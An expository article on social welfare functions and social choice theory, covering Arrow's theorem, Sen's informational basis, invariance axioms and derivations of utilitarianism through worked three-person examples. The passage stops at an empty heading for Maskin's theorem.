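# Social welfare functions and the informational basis of aggregation

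## What a social welfare function is

A social welfare function is a rule for ranking states of affairs for a group, based on how well off each member is in them. Economists use such rules to compare tax schedules, income distributions and health programmes. Philosophers use them to state precisely what utilitarians and egalitarians disagree about. The subject belongs to social choice theory, which studies how to combine individuals' preferences or interests into a judgment for the group. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a book that gave the field its modern form and included a theorem that seemed to show that no acceptable rule exists. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen argued that the problem arose because Arrow's rules could use so little information about people, and he built a framework for studying which rules are possible as that information varies.

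Take three people and three policies, and suppose for the moment that everyone accepts the following numbers as measures of welfare.

| Policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sum | Product | Worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 16 | 27 | 160 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 9 | 21 | 288 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |

Adding up people's welfare ranks the policies A, B, C, and multiplying it ranks them B, A, C. Leximin, which compares the worst-off person under each policy and moves to the next worst off if there is a tie, ranks them C, B, A. Each policy therefore comes first under one of the rules, even though all three rules use the same numbers from the table.

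The three rankings rely on different facts about welfare, as a comparison of A with B shows. The sum depends on gains and losses. In a move from B to A, person 1 loses 3, person 2 gains 2 and person 3 gains 7, for a net gain of 6, so the sum ranks A higher. The product depends on proportions. Person 1 keeps a quarter of her welfare, person 2 ends up with five quarters of his and person 3 with sixteen ninths, and these fractions multiply to less than one, so the product ranks B higher. Leximin also ranks B higher, but it uses only the fact that the worst-off person under B is better off than the worst-off person under A. Someone who doubts that one person's loss of 3 can be weighed against another's gain of 7 therefore cannot use the sum, but may still be able to use leximin.

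### Profiles, functionals and orderings

The columns of the table form a *utility profile*, which is a list of utility functions, one per person, giving each person's welfare in every alternative. Person 1's utility function assigns 1 to A, 4 to B and 5 to C. Each row is a welfare vector, which gives each person's welfare under one policy. A *social welfare functional*, Sen's term, is a rule that turns each utility profile into one social ranking of the alternatives. The ranking must be complete (it covers every pair) and transitive (an alternative that ranks no lower than a second, which itself ranks no lower than a third, also ranks no lower than the third). The rule must produce such a ranking for every profile in its domain, including hypothetical ones.

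A *social welfare ordering* is simpler than a functional. It is a single ranking of welfare vectors that makes no mention of policies, such as "the vector with the larger sum is better". A functional need not come from any such ordering. It could add up welfare for some profiles and go by the worst off for others, or it could put A above B because A is the older custom. The extreme case is the "imposed" functional, which returns the same ranking for every profile and is the first example in d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*.

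The term "social welfare function" has more than one meaning. Arrow's function takes people's rankings as its input, with no utility numbers. Many economists, following Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson, use the term for a formula W that gives each welfare vector a number, higher for better vectors. In Sen's scheme, such a formula represents a social welfare ordering, if the ordering has one. The ordering by sums has such a formula, but leximin does not, because no assignment of real numbers to vectors reproduces its ranking.

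The numbers can measure something other than happiness. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) use "utility" and "well-being" as synonyms and ask for a comprehensive notion of well-being, so that liberty and autonomy count through what they contribute to a person's life. d'Aspremont and Gevers prefer the neutral term "evaluation function" because an observer could also enter an index of each person's goods or capabilities. Some health economists apply these rules directly to measures of individual health.

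### Arrow's theorem and Sen's change of input

According to Sen's *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), Jeremy Bentham and the utilitarian economists after him compared people's gains and losses and added them up. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others, under the influence of logical positivism, persuaded their colleagues that such comparisons have no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind," Robbins wrote. Critics rejected the comparisons, rather than attacking the utilitarians for ignoring how welfare is distributed, and so lost the means to discuss distribution. They were left with the Pareto comparison, which counts a change as an improvement if it is good for everybody but gives no ranking when interests conflict. Bergson and Samuelson looked for a criterion that applied more widely, and Arrow continued the search.

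Arrow considered rules that take only each person's ranking of the alternatives and turn these into a social ranking. He set four conditions for such a rule, which Roberts (2006) states compactly in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. The rule must work for every possible list of individual rankings (unrestricted domain). It must put x above y whenever everyone does (Pareto). Its ranking of x and y must depend only on how people rank those two (independence). And there must be no dictator, a person whose strict preferences become society's whatever the others prefer. Arrow proved that with at least three alternatives and a finite group of two or more people, no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting, for example, fails the first. If one person ranks x, y, z, another y, z, x and another z, x, y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, so majority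 voting doesn't produce a ranking.

In the table, persons 2 and 3 rank the policies A, B, C, and person 1 ranks them C, B, A. A rule of Arrow's type uses only these rankings, so it has to return the same social ranking whether person 1's welfare is 1, 4 and 5 or 101, 104 and 105, even though the second set of numbers would make her by far the best off of the three under every policy.

d'Aspremont and Gevers make the same point with a cake. Three selfish people have an equal claim to it. In every available division person 1 gets less than a third, and the other two split the rest evenly. Majority voting produces no cycle here. Neither does the Borda count, which scores an option by how many others each voter places below it. But both methods rank highest the division that leaves person 1 with the least. As voting procedures they may be perfectly decent; as ways of judging whether a division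 is fair they are hopeless.

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen made utility functions the input to aggregation. Utility numbers contain far more information than rankings, and not all of it may be meaningful, so one must decide which facts in a profile a rule may use. Sen called these facts the *informational basis*. Theorists specify it with an *invariance axiom*, which requires the social ranking to stay the same when someone rewrites the numbers in a way that preserves the permitted information. Arrow's framework is the special case in which two profiles are equivalent whenever each person ranks the alternatives the same way in both. Other axioms allow comparisons of welfare levels, gains or ratios between people. Sen showed in the same book that Arrow's impossibility result still holds if each person's welfare is measured more finely but not compared with anyone else's.

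Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, later extended the idea to the conditions that theorists place on social judgments, including principles of liberty and equality. He treats each condition as a way of ruling out the use of some type of information. Every axiom below can usefully be read this way.

To use this richer input, somebody has to choose the utility numbers before applying the functional. d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that the ranking of income distributions depends heavily on how quickly each person's utility flattens out as income rises, and that thoroughly rational observers can disagree completely about this. Sen's framework can show which of these observers' value judgments are compatible with each other, but it does not settle their disagreement.

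### The welfarism theorem

A functional is unwieldy because it assigns a separate ranking to every possible profile. Most of the theory instead uses a single ordering of utility vectors, which the welfarism theorem justifies. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, credit the theorem to Sen and Peter Hammond, and note that Sen adapted an earlier result of d'Aspremont and Gevers.

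Suppose that there are at least three alternatives and that the functional accepts every possible profile. Suppose also that it meets two conditions.

- Pareto indifference: if everyone is equally well off in x and in y, then x and y are equally good.
- Independence: the ranking of two alternatives depends only on people's welfare in those two. If two profiles agree on the welfare vector of x and on the welfare vector of y, the functional ranks x and y the same way in both.

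Then there is a single social welfare ordering such that, in every profile, x is at least as good as y exactly when that ordering ranks x's vector at least as high as y's. The converse also holds.

The proof uses a third alternative to show that the ranking of one pair of alternatives carries over to another pair. Suppose that in some profile x has the vector u, y has the vector v, and the functional ranks x at least as high as y. Suppose also that in a different profile two alternatives x′ and y′ have the vectors u and v, respectively. We want to show that x′ ranks at least as high as y′ in that second profile. With three or more alternatives, we can always pick an alternative r other than y and y′.

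1. Take a profile in which x and r both have u, and y has v. By independence x is still at least as good as y. By Pareto indifference r is exactly as good as x. So r is at least as good as y.
2. Take a profile in which r has u, and y and y′ both have v. Independence preserves the verdict on r and y, and Pareto indifference puts y′ level with y. So r is at least as good as y′.
3. Take a profile in which r and x′ both have u, and y′ has v. By the same two moves x′ is at least as good as y′.

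By independence again, this last ranking also holds for the original profile. The argument relies throughout on unrestricted domain, which guarantees that the intermediate profiles are in the function's domain.

So the ranking of two alternatives depends only on their vectors, u and v, and not on their names or the rest of the profile. We can define an ordering on the vectors themselves by calling u at least as good as v if, in some profile, an alternative with vector u ranks at least as high as one with vector v. Any two vectors occur together in some profile, so the ordering is complete. Any three do as well, so the ordering inherits transitivity from the functional's rankings. This is another place where the proof needs three alternatives.

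The Borda count violates independence, so no ordering of vectors can reproduce it. Suppose x gives two people (1, 2) and y gives them (2, 1). If a third option z gives (0.5, 1.5), the count ranks x above y. If z gives (1.5, 0.5) instead, the count ranks y above x, even though the vectors of x and y have not changed.

The theorem implies *welfarism*, the view that only people's welfare in two alternatives matters for ranking them. This is a strong conclusion from two conditions that look mild, and most of its strength comes from Pareto indifference. Blackorby and Bossert defend that condition with Robert Goodin's principle that if one alternative is socially better than another, it should be better for at least one person. Otherwise, society risks recommending empty gestures that benefit nobody and may harm some. People who think that rights, or the goods a person commands, matter apart from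 welfare will not accept this.

In 1980 Roberts announced a theorem that drops Pareto indifference and keeps Arrow's own Pareto condition, which covers only cases where everyone is strictly better off. Under this weaker condition, together with unrestricted domain, independence and a mild continuity requirement, he claimed that there is still a continuous function W of the welfare vector such that an alternative with a higher W is always socially better. Facts other than welfare can then decide only between alternatives with equal W. Hammond (1996), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, found that the continuity requirement was too weak by constructing a two-person rule whose W is discontinuous at a single point, and he repaired the theorem with a slightly stronger requirement.

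### Conditions on the ordering

Given the theorem, theorists state their further conditions directly on vectors. *Anonymity* requires that swapping which person has which welfare level leave the ranking unchanged, so (1, 10, 16) and (16, 1, 10) are equally good. Under *weak Pareto*, an alternative that is better for everyone is socially better. Under *strong Pareto*, an alternative that is better for someone and worse for no one is socially better. A rule based only on the welfare of the worst off satisfies weak Pareto but not strong Pareto, since it ties (5, 5, 5) with (5, 9, 9). Leximin ranks (5, 9, 9) higher, as strong Pareto requires.

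*Continuity* requires that small changes in people's welfare not cause abrupt changes in the social ranking. d'Aspremont and Gevers motivate it by the worry that small measurement errors could otherwise have large effects. Leximin violates continuity. It ranks (5.001, 6, 6) above (5, 9, 9), and would do so if the 5.001 were any other number above 5, but it ranks (5, 6, 6) below (5, 9, 9).

*Separability* requires that the ranking of policies not depend on the welfare of people whom the choice does not affect. Suppose we add a fourth person to the table, with the same welfare under all three policies. A rule based only on the welfare of the worst off still ranks C first if the fourth person's welfare is 20, but ranks all three policies equally if it is 0, so the rule violates separability. The sum and leximin satisfy it, as does the product when all the numbers are positive. An analyst who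 accepts separability need not settle exactly who belongs to the society, provided that everyone with a stake is included.

The *Pigou–Dalton principle*, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, favors equality. It counts a transfer of welfare from a better-off to a worse-off person as an improvement if the transfer keeps the total the same and does not reverse their positions. For example, moving one unit from person 3 to person 1 in B, (4, 8, 9), gives (5, 8, 8). The product rises from 288 to 320, and leximin also ranks the new distribution higher, but the sum is still 21, so utilitarianism ranks the two equally. Blackorby and Bossert use a much weaker condition, minimal equity, which only excludes an extreme preference for inequality and which the sum satisfies.

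Sen compares the search for a rule to brinkmanship. Each added axiom eliminates some candidates, and the aim is to stop when exactly one is left, a step short of impossibility. The conditions in this list leave more than one rule. The sum violates Pigou–Dalton and leximin violates continuity, but the product, on positive numbers, satisfies every condition. So does the sum of the square roots of people's welfare, which ranks A first, while the product ranks B first.

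## Which comparisons of welfare count as information

Stronger ethical conditions might decide between the product and the sum of square roots. We can also use Sen's framework to narrow the choice, by asking which features of a utility profile are facts about people and which depend on the choice of numerical scale.

The same question arises for temperature. A day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as a day at 10 °C, because in Fahrenheit the temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees. But the rise from 10 to 20 °C is twice the rise from 20 to 25 °C on both scales (18 and 9 degrees in Fahrenheit). *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel, 2023) uses the example of mass. Grams and kilograms represent the same facts, so any difference between the numbers is an artefact of the scale.

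### Rewriting the numbers

We can rewrite a utility profile by applying a function φᵢ to each person i's welfare in every alternative. The function must be increasing, so that she still ranks the alternatives as before. An informational basis specifies which of these rewritings are permitted, meaning that they change only the numbers and not the welfare facts the numbers represent. For the invariance axiom, two profiles are equivalent if a permitted rewriting turns one into the other.

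Where the welfarism theorem applies, we can state the axiom for vectors. For any two welfare vectors u and v and any permitted rewriting φ, u must be at least as good as v exactly when φ(u) is at least as good as φ(v).

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, call a statement about welfare *meaningful* if it is true in all equivalent profiles or false in all of them. Suppose person 1 has 1 under policy A and 4 under policy B, and person 2 has 10 under A. Suppose also that multiplying person 1's numbers by 20 and leaving everyone else's alone gives an equivalent profile. "Person 2 is better off than person 1 in A" is true before the multiplication but false after it, when person 1 has 20, so it is not meaningful and a rule cannot rely on it. "Person 1 is better off in B than in A" is still true, because she now has 80 in B and 20 in A.

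The more rewritings we permit, the less information remains and the stronger the invariance axiom becomes, because each additional rewriting makes more profiles equivalent and the rule must give equivalent profiles the same ranking. A formula in d'Aspremont and Gevers's survey illustrates the difference. Suppose that there are three people and three policies, and that all nine welfare numbers are different. If a rule may use only each person's own ranking, each person has 6 possible rankings, so the rule can distinguish 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cases. If it may also compare one person's welfare level with another's, every ordering of the nine numbers is a separate case, and there are 362,880 of them. If we permit no rewriting at all, every number has a meaning of its own and the axiom excludes no rules.

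Some people restrict the information because they believe that nobody can know how one person's gain compares with another's. Others think that we can make the comparison but that it should not count. Both groups use the same axiom, although Nebel doubts that limits on measurement are enough to justify it.

### Comparisons within one life

Arrow's framework, *ordinal non-comparability*, uses the least information. We can apply any increasing function φᵢ to person i's welfare numbers, with a different function for each person, without changing the information they carry. d'Aspremont and Gevers compare such a profile to a set of contour maps, one per person, which show which way is uphill but can't be compared with one another.

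Under *cardinal non-comparability*, we may replace person i's number u with aᵢ + bᵢu, where bᵢ is positive and both constants can differ between people. This is an increasing affine function, like the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit (32 + 1.8u). We can still compare a person's gains with her other gains. If person 1 gains 3 from A to B and 1 from B to C, the ratio of those gains stays three to one whatever a₁ and b₁ we choose.

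Choices between gambles could supply this kind of information. Suppose person 1 maximizes expected utility, as in the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives her C with probability 3/4 and A with probability 1/4, then B lies three quarters of the way from A to C on her scale, just as 4 lies three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. But her choices don't show whether the distance from A to B is longer or shorter for her than for person 2.

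### Comparisons between people

Under *unit comparability*, u may become aᵢ + bu, where each person has her own constant aᵢ but b is the same for everyone. We can now compare gains and losses between people. In a move from A to B, person 3 loses 7 and person 1 gains 3, so his loss is more than twice her gain. We still cannot say who is better off, because we may add any constant to person 1's numbers.

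The ratios between gains give more information than a ranking of gains by size. The welfare levels 1, 2, 4 and 1, 2, 5 rank all the possible gains in the same order, but the step from the middle level to the highest is twice the step from the lowest to the middle in the first case and three times in the second. Roberts explains why a utilitarian needs the ratios. Suppose that one person gains more than either of two others loses. If she gains 5 and they lose 4 and 3, total welfare falls. If she gains 9 and they lose the same amounts, it rises, although the ranking of the gains and losses is the same. But when there are enough other alternatives to compare with, a ranking of gains alone determines the ratios.

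Under *level comparability*, we may replace each person's utility u with φ(u), where φ is any increasing function that is the same for everyone. We can say that person 1 under A is worse off than person 2 under C, because 1 is less than 5 and every increasing function preserves this order. The sizes of gaps between utilities are not meaningful, since φ can turn 1, 2, 3 into 1, 2, 100.

Under *cardinal full comparability*, we can replace each person's welfare u with a + bu, using the same a and b > 0 for everyone. This lets us compare levels, compare gains, and compare the gap between two people with a gain to a third. The ability to compare levels and to compare gains is not enough for this last comparison.

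Roberts shows that this basis is restrictive, although economists tend to regard it as rich. Suppose that a rule ranks (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally. Replacing each number u with 5 + u/2 turns (8, 14) into (9, 12), and replacing it with 2u − 10 turns (8, 14) into (6, 18). Both leave (10, 10) unchanged, so the rule has to rank all four vectors equally. It therefore cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. It also cannot take into account whether everyone is destitute or everyone is rich, since adding the same constant to every number cannot change the ranking.

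### A natural zero or a natural unit

A *ratio scale* has a fixed zero, which might stand for the worst possible outcome or for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. If each person has a separate unit, u may be rescaled to bᵢu. If everyone shares a unit, u may be rescaled only to bu, with the same b for everyone. With separate units we can say that person 1 is four times as well off in B as in A, and with a common unit we can also say that person 3 in A is sixteen times as well off as person 1.

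Ratios make sense only for numbers with the same sign. As d'Aspremont and Gevers point out, it would be odd for a manager to compute the ratio of one branch's profit to another's loss. They also note that separate ratio scales for each person still allow one comparison between people, because everyone has the same zero. If person 1 is above zero and person 2 is below it, they stay that way under every permitted rescaling.

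A *translation scale* has a fixed unit and an arbitrary zero. Person i's welfare number u may become aᵢ + u if each person has a separate zero, or a + u if everyone shares one. Because the unit is fixed, the size of a gain is meaningful in itself, not just in proportion to other gains. Taking logarithms turns a ratio scale on positive numbers into a translation scale, since log(bu) = log b + log u. Every result about ratio scales on positive numbers therefore has a counterpart for translation scales.

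The table gives an example of a meaningful statement for each class, using the three policies. The last column lists the classes just below each class, which have less information.

| Class | Person i's number u may become | A meaningful statement | Permits more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal non-comparability | φᵢ(u) | Person 2 is better off in A than in B | – |
| Cardinal non-comparability | aᵢ + bᵢu | Person 2 loses more from B to C than from A to B | Ordinal non-comparability |
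| Level comparability | φ(u) | In C, everyone is equally well off | Ordinal non-comparability |
| Unit comparability | aᵢ + bu | Person 3 loses more from A to B than person 2 does | Cardinal non-comparability |
| Cardinal full comparability | a + bu | In A, the gap between persons 2 and 3 is twice person 1's gain from A to B | Level comparability, unit comparability |
| Ratio scale, separate units | bᵢu | Person 2 is twice as well off in A as in C | Cardinal non-comparability |
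| Ratio scale, common unit | bu | In B, person 2 is twice as well off as person 1 | Separate ratio scales, cardinal full comparability |
| Translation scale, separate zeros | aᵢ + u | Person 3 loses exactly 7 from A to B | Unit comparability |
| Translation scale, common zero | a + u | In A, person 3 is exactly 15 above person 1 | Separate translation scales, cardinal full comparability |

The classes cannot all be ranked from least to most informative. Unit comparability and level comparability each permit comparisons that the other rules out. The same is true of the common ratio scale and the common translation scale, which are among the most informative classes.

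### Why finer measurement of each person does not help

Under independence, cardinal non-comparability is equivalent to ordinal non-comparability, so its extra information about each person does not allow any more rules. Sen observed this in 1970, and Blackorby and Bossert give a short proof.

Suppose a social welfare ordering satisfies invariance for cardinal non-comparability. Take any two vectors u and v and any increasing functions φᵢ, one per person. We want to show that the ordering ranks φ(u) and φ(v) the same way as u and v.

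1. For each person, only the two numbers uᵢ and vᵢ matter. If they are different, draw a straight line through the points (uᵢ, φᵢ(uᵢ)) and (vᵢ, φᵢ(vᵢ)). Its slope is bᵢ = (φᵢ(vᵢ) − φᵢ(uᵢ)) / (vᵢ − uᵢ), which is positive because φᵢ is increasing. Its intercept is aᵢ = φᵢ(uᵢ) − bᵢuᵢ.
2. If uᵢ and vᵢ are equal, let bᵢ = 1 and aᵢ = φᵢ(uᵢ) − uᵢ.
3. In both cases the affine function with these constants has the same values as φᵢ at uᵢ and at vᵢ. Cardinal invariance permits this rewriting, so the ranking stays the same.

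The converse is immediate, because every affine function with a positive slope is increasing.

Suppose that person 1's φ₁ is the logarithm to base 2. Her numbers in A and B, 1 and 4, become 0 and 2. The function −2/3 + (2/3)u also turns 1 into 0 and 4 into 2. The two functions differ at C, where the logarithm gives about 2.32 and the linear function about 2.67. Comparing one of her gains with another requires at least three alternatives, and independence rules out using the third when we rank the other two.

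Independence could be relaxed to let the ranking of two alternatives depend on people's welfare in a third. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, adapt an argument by Julian Blau to show that this makes no difference unless the ranking may depend on welfare in every alternative. Suppose there are four alternatives, w, x, y and z, and the ranking of any three depends only on welfare in those three. Take two profiles that agree on x and y. Construct a new profile that has the same welfare as both of them in x and y, the same as the first in z, and the same as the second in w. Then x and y must be ranked the same way in the new profile as in the first, because those two agree on x, y and z, and the same way as in the second, because those two agree on w, x and y. So the ranking of x and y depends only on welfare in x and y.

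A rule that takes every alternative into account can use cardinal information without comparisons between people. *Relative utilitarianism* rescales each person's numbers so that her worst alternative is 0 and her best is 1, and adds them up. In the example, A scores 2, B about 1.71 and C 1, and multiplying person 1's original numbers by 10 does not change these scores. The rule's disadvantage, as Arrow pointed out, is that the ranking can depend on an alternative that nobody wants. Suppose we add a policy D, the worst option for everyone, which gives the three people 0, −10 and −10. After rescaling, B scores about 2.43, C about 2.33 and A 2.2, so A falls from first place to third. d’Aspremont and Gevers think that this objection loses its force if the set of alternatives always includes the worst outcome imaginable for each person.

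### Dictatorship and the need for comparisons

In the version of Arrow's theorem that Blackorby and Bossert use, ruling out comparisons of welfare between people leaves only dictatorship. An ordering satisfies weak Pareto, continuity and invariance for ordinal non-comparability if and only if one person's welfare alone determines the ranking. The same is true for cardinal non-comparability, because the two invariance axioms are equivalent. Dropping continuity also allows a hierarchy of dictators, in which person 2 decides whenever person 1 is indifferent, and so on. Such a hierarchy is hardly more attractive, although it satisfies strong Pareto.

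If we require anonymity, nothing is left. The proof for two people is short.

1. By anonymity, (1, 2) and (2, 1) are equally good.
2. Rewrite person 1's numbers as 3u − 2 and person 2's as u + 1. Then (1, 2) becomes (1, 3), and (2, 1) becomes (4, 2). By invariance, these are equally good too.
3. By anonymity, (4, 2) is exactly as good as (2, 4). So (1, 3) is exactly as good as (2, 4).

But both people are better off in (2, 4), so this violates weak Pareto. A similar construction works for larger groups.

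The obvious response is to allow some comparisons between people, but not every kind helps. Suppose people's welfare scales share an arbitrary zero but have separate units, so that person i's welfare level u may become a + bᵢu. This looks like a compromise between cardinal non-comparability and cardinal full comparability. Each of the following steps uses a transformation of this type.

1. Add 20 to everyone's numbers, so that person 1 has u + 20.
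2. Double person 1's numbers, which gives her 2u + 40.
3. Subtract 20 from everyone's numbers. Person 1 now has 2u + 20, and the others are back where they started.
4. Halve person 1's numbers, which gives her u + 10.

The ranking must stay the same at every step, so it must stay the same when we add 10 to person 1's numbers alone, which changes only her zero. By combining such steps we can reach any rewriting of the form aᵢ + bᵢu. d'Aspremont and Gevers proved in 1977 that this class is therefore equivalent to cardinal non-comparability when utilities may take any value. They credit the result to a suggestion by Sen.

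The steps above don't work for a ratio scale with a separate unit for each person, because its zero is fixed. If welfare is always positive, the Nash product satisfies the invariance axiom. But Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, proved that if welfare can also be negative, weak Pareto and continuity again leave only dictatorship. Nebel (2023) gave a simpler proof in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*. Its main idea is easiest to see with two people.

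Let 0 stand for the vector (0, 0). By rescaling each person's numbers, we can turn any vector with no zeros into any other vector with the same pattern of signs, without changing 0. So all vectors with the same pattern compare with 0 in the same way. Suppose that every vector with one person above zero and the other below is worse than 0. By weak Pareto, vectors with one person at zero and the other below, such as (0, −1), are also worse than 0. By continuity, any vector close enough to 0 is better than (0, −1), so (−δ, 0) is better than (0, −1) for some small δ > 0. Likewise, (0, −ε) is better than (−δ, 0) for some small ε > 0. But multiplying person 2's numbers by ε turns (0, −1) into (0, −ε) and leaves (−δ, 0) unchanged. So (−δ, 0) must be better than (0, −ε), which is a contradiction.

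At least one mixed pattern is therefore better than 0. Suppose it is the one with person 1 above zero and person 2 below. A parallel argument shows that the opposite pattern is worse than 0, so the sign of person 1's welfare determines how any vector compares with 0. By rescaling and continuity, person 1's welfare also determines all other comparisons.

### Three tests on the example

The table below uses the three policies to show which rules depend on which facts. Each row rewrites the original numbers in a different way, and each cell gives the resulting ranking, best policy first.

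| Rewriting | Sum | Product | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | B, A, C | C, B, A |
| Multiply person 1's numbers by 10 | C, B, A | B, A, C | A, B, C |
| Add 10 to person 1's numbers | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Take everyone's logarithms (base 2) | B, A, C | B, C, A | C, B, A |

Multiplying person 1's numbers by 10 gives A = (10, 10, 16), B = (40, 8, 9) and C = (50, 5, 5). The sums are now 36, 57 and 60, so the ranking by sums reverses. Leximin reverses too, since the worst-off person has 10 in A, 8 in B and 5 in C. Every policy's product rises by a factor of 10, so the ranking by products stays the same. So if each person's unit is arbitrary, neither the sum nor leximin can be used to rank the policies.

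Adding 10 to person 1's numbers raises the sum of each policy by 10, so the ranking by sums doesn't change. But the products become 1,760, 1,008 and 375, so A now ranks ahead of B. The leximin ranking also changes, because person 1, who was the worst off in A and B, no longer is. If each person's zero is arbitrary, neither the product nor leximin can be used to rank the policies.

Taking logarithms preserves the order of all nine numbers, which is all that leximin uses. The sums of the logarithms are about 7.32 for A, 8.17 for B and 6.97 for C. They rank the three in the same order as the products of the original numbers, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. So if we can compare levels but not gains, we cannot use the sum.

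If the ranking changes, the rule violates the invariance axiom. An unchanged ranking in one example doesn't prove that the rule satisfies the axiom, but in each case above the reason it stays the same applies to any set of policies. The tests also don't cover every class. Cardinal full comparability, for example, allows us to add 10 to everyone's numbers but not to person 1's alone. Adding 10 to everyone's makes the product 5,720 for A and 4,788 for B, so the product rule violates invariance there as well.

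### Which rules survive

Multiplying person 1's numbers by 10 changes the ranking given by the sum of square roots, which then puts B first and A last. Someone who thinks that each person has her own unit but that everyone has the same zero can therefore use the product but not the sum of square roots. If everyone also has the same unit, both can be used, and choosing between them requires some other reason.

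The table below applies this kind of reasoning to every class. It assumes at least three people, anonymity, strong Pareto and separability, and excludes rules that ever prefer the more unequal of two distributions with the same total. It lists the remaining continuous rules, plus leximin wherever it satisfies the invariance axiom. Blackorby and Bossert collect most of the theorems behind the table, and Weymark and Tsui prove the results for separate ratio scales.

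| Class | Values of welfare | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal or cardinal non-comparability | Any | None (dictatorship, if we give up anonymity and strong Pareto) |
| Unit comparability | Any | The sum (weighted sums, if we give up anonymity) |
| Level comparability | Any | Leximin |
| Cardinal full comparability | Any | The sum; leximin |
| Ratio scale, separate units | Positive | The Nash product (weighted products, if we give up anonymity) |
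| Ratio scale, separate units | Any | None (dictatorship, if we give up anonymity and strong Pareto) |
| Ratio scale, common unit | Positive | The sum; the Nash product; sums of certain powers of welfare, such as the square root; leximin |
| Ratio scale, common unit | Any | The sum; the sum with extra weight on negative numbers; leximin |
| Translation scale, separate zeros | Any | The sum (weighted sums, if we give up anonymity) |
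| Translation scale, common zero | Any | The sum; the sum of −e^(−γu) for any positive γ; leximin |

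## Utilitarianism and comparisons of gains

The sum appears in more rows of this table than any other rule, and it is the only rule left when we can compare people's gains but not their levels of welfare. Utilitarians adopted it long before anyone proved results of this kind. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that Bentham never said why we should add people's gains and losses rather than combine them in some other way, and that John Stuart Mill said little more.

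### The case for adding

Utilitarians see summing welfare as a form of impartiality, because a gain to one person matters as much as an equal gain to anyone else, however well off each already is. Blackorby and colleagues turn this idea into an axiom, *incremental equity*: if one person's welfare changes by a given amount while everyone else's stays the same, it makes no difference whose welfare changes.

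Under incremental equity, giving a fixed amount of welfare to one person is as good as giving it to another. If two people have welfare (1, 6), giving 5 to the second produces (1, 11) and giving 5 to the first produces (6, 6), so these are equally good. Similarly, starting from (5, 6) and giving 1 to either person shows that (5, 7) is as good as (6, 6). In general, any vector is as good as the equal distribution with the same total, and weak Pareto ranks equal distributions by their total. Incremental equity and weak Pareto therefore rank all vectors by their sum, without any invariance axiom.

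An egalitarian will object that this assumes what it should prove. She would give 5 units of welfare to the person who has 1 rather than the person who has 6. The utilitarian replies that the 5 units already measure everything the gain does for its recipient, including how badly she needed it, so counting it for more because the recipient is badly off would mean valuing something beyond the good it does her.

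### When only gains are comparable

In 1977 d'Aspremont and Gevers derived utilitarianism without assuming anything like incremental equity. They proved that a social welfare functional satisfies independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and invariance for unit comparability if and only if it ranks alternatives by total welfare. They adapted the proof from John Milnor's work on decisions under uncertainty. The welfarism theorem lets us work with welfare vectors, and the main step is to show that any two vectors with the same total, such as (1, 11) and (5, 7), are equally good.

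1. Arrange each vector from the smallest number to the largest. Anonymity allows this, and here both are already in order.
2. In each position, subtract the smaller of the two numbers from both vectors. This means subtracting 1 in the first position and 7 in the second, which leaves (0, 4) and (4, 0). Unit comparability allows us to subtract a different constant for each person, so the new vectors must compare in the same way as the old ones.
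3. Reorder again. By anonymity (4, 0) is exactly as good as (0, 4), and the two vectors are now identical.

So (1, 11) and (5, 7) are equally good. With more people we may have to repeat the steps, but each round adds at least one zero to each vector, so the process ends.

If the totals differ, the argument also uses strong Pareto. In the example of the three policies, A is (1, 10, 16) and B is (4, 8, 9), which has 6 less in total. Adding 2 to everyone in B gives (6, 10, 11). Subtracting the smaller number in each position leaves (0, 0, 5) for A and (5, 0, 0) for the improved B, so A and the improved B are equally good. The improved B is better for everyone than B, so by strong Pareto it is better than B, and therefore A is too.

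The proof only subtracts constants and never multiplies the numbers, so the sum is also the only rule for a translation scale with separate zeros.

The sum is insensitive to inequality because of the invariance axiom. If we add 10 to person 1's numbers, (1, 11) becomes (11, 11) and (5, 7) becomes (15, 7). The first vector looked more unequal before the change but now looks perfectly equal. If each person's zero is arbitrary, there is no fact about which distribution is more equal, so a rule that satisfies the axiom cannot take inequality into account. Someone who believes we can tell who is worse off will therefore see no reason to accept the axiom.

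d'Aspremont (1994), in *Welfarism and Interpersonal Comparisons*, uses the theorem to give another proof of an impossibility like Arrow's. A rule that makes no comparisons between people satisfies invariance for unit comparability automatically, because non-comparability permits more rewritings. With strong Pareto and anonymity, the rule then has to be the sum. But non-comparability also permits us to multiply one person's numbers by 10, and this can reverse a ranking by sums, as it did for the three policies. Arrow had written that he could not find a proof for the sum of utilities that differed in essence from his general one.

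Generalized utilitarianism adds up g(u) instead of u. Blackorby and colleagues prove that such a rule satisfies an invariance axiom only if every permitted rewriting has the form g⁻¹(aᵢ + b·g(u)), which for square roots is (aᵢ + b√u)². The rule therefore needs at least unit comparability of the transformed numbers g(u). Blackorby and colleagues find information of this kind difficult to justify unless g is a straight line, and count this as an important advantage of the utilitarian sum. For square roots, the advantage disappears if welfare has a natural zero and a common unit, because multiplying everyone's welfare by the same number has the required form with aᵢ = 0.

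### Maskin's theorem

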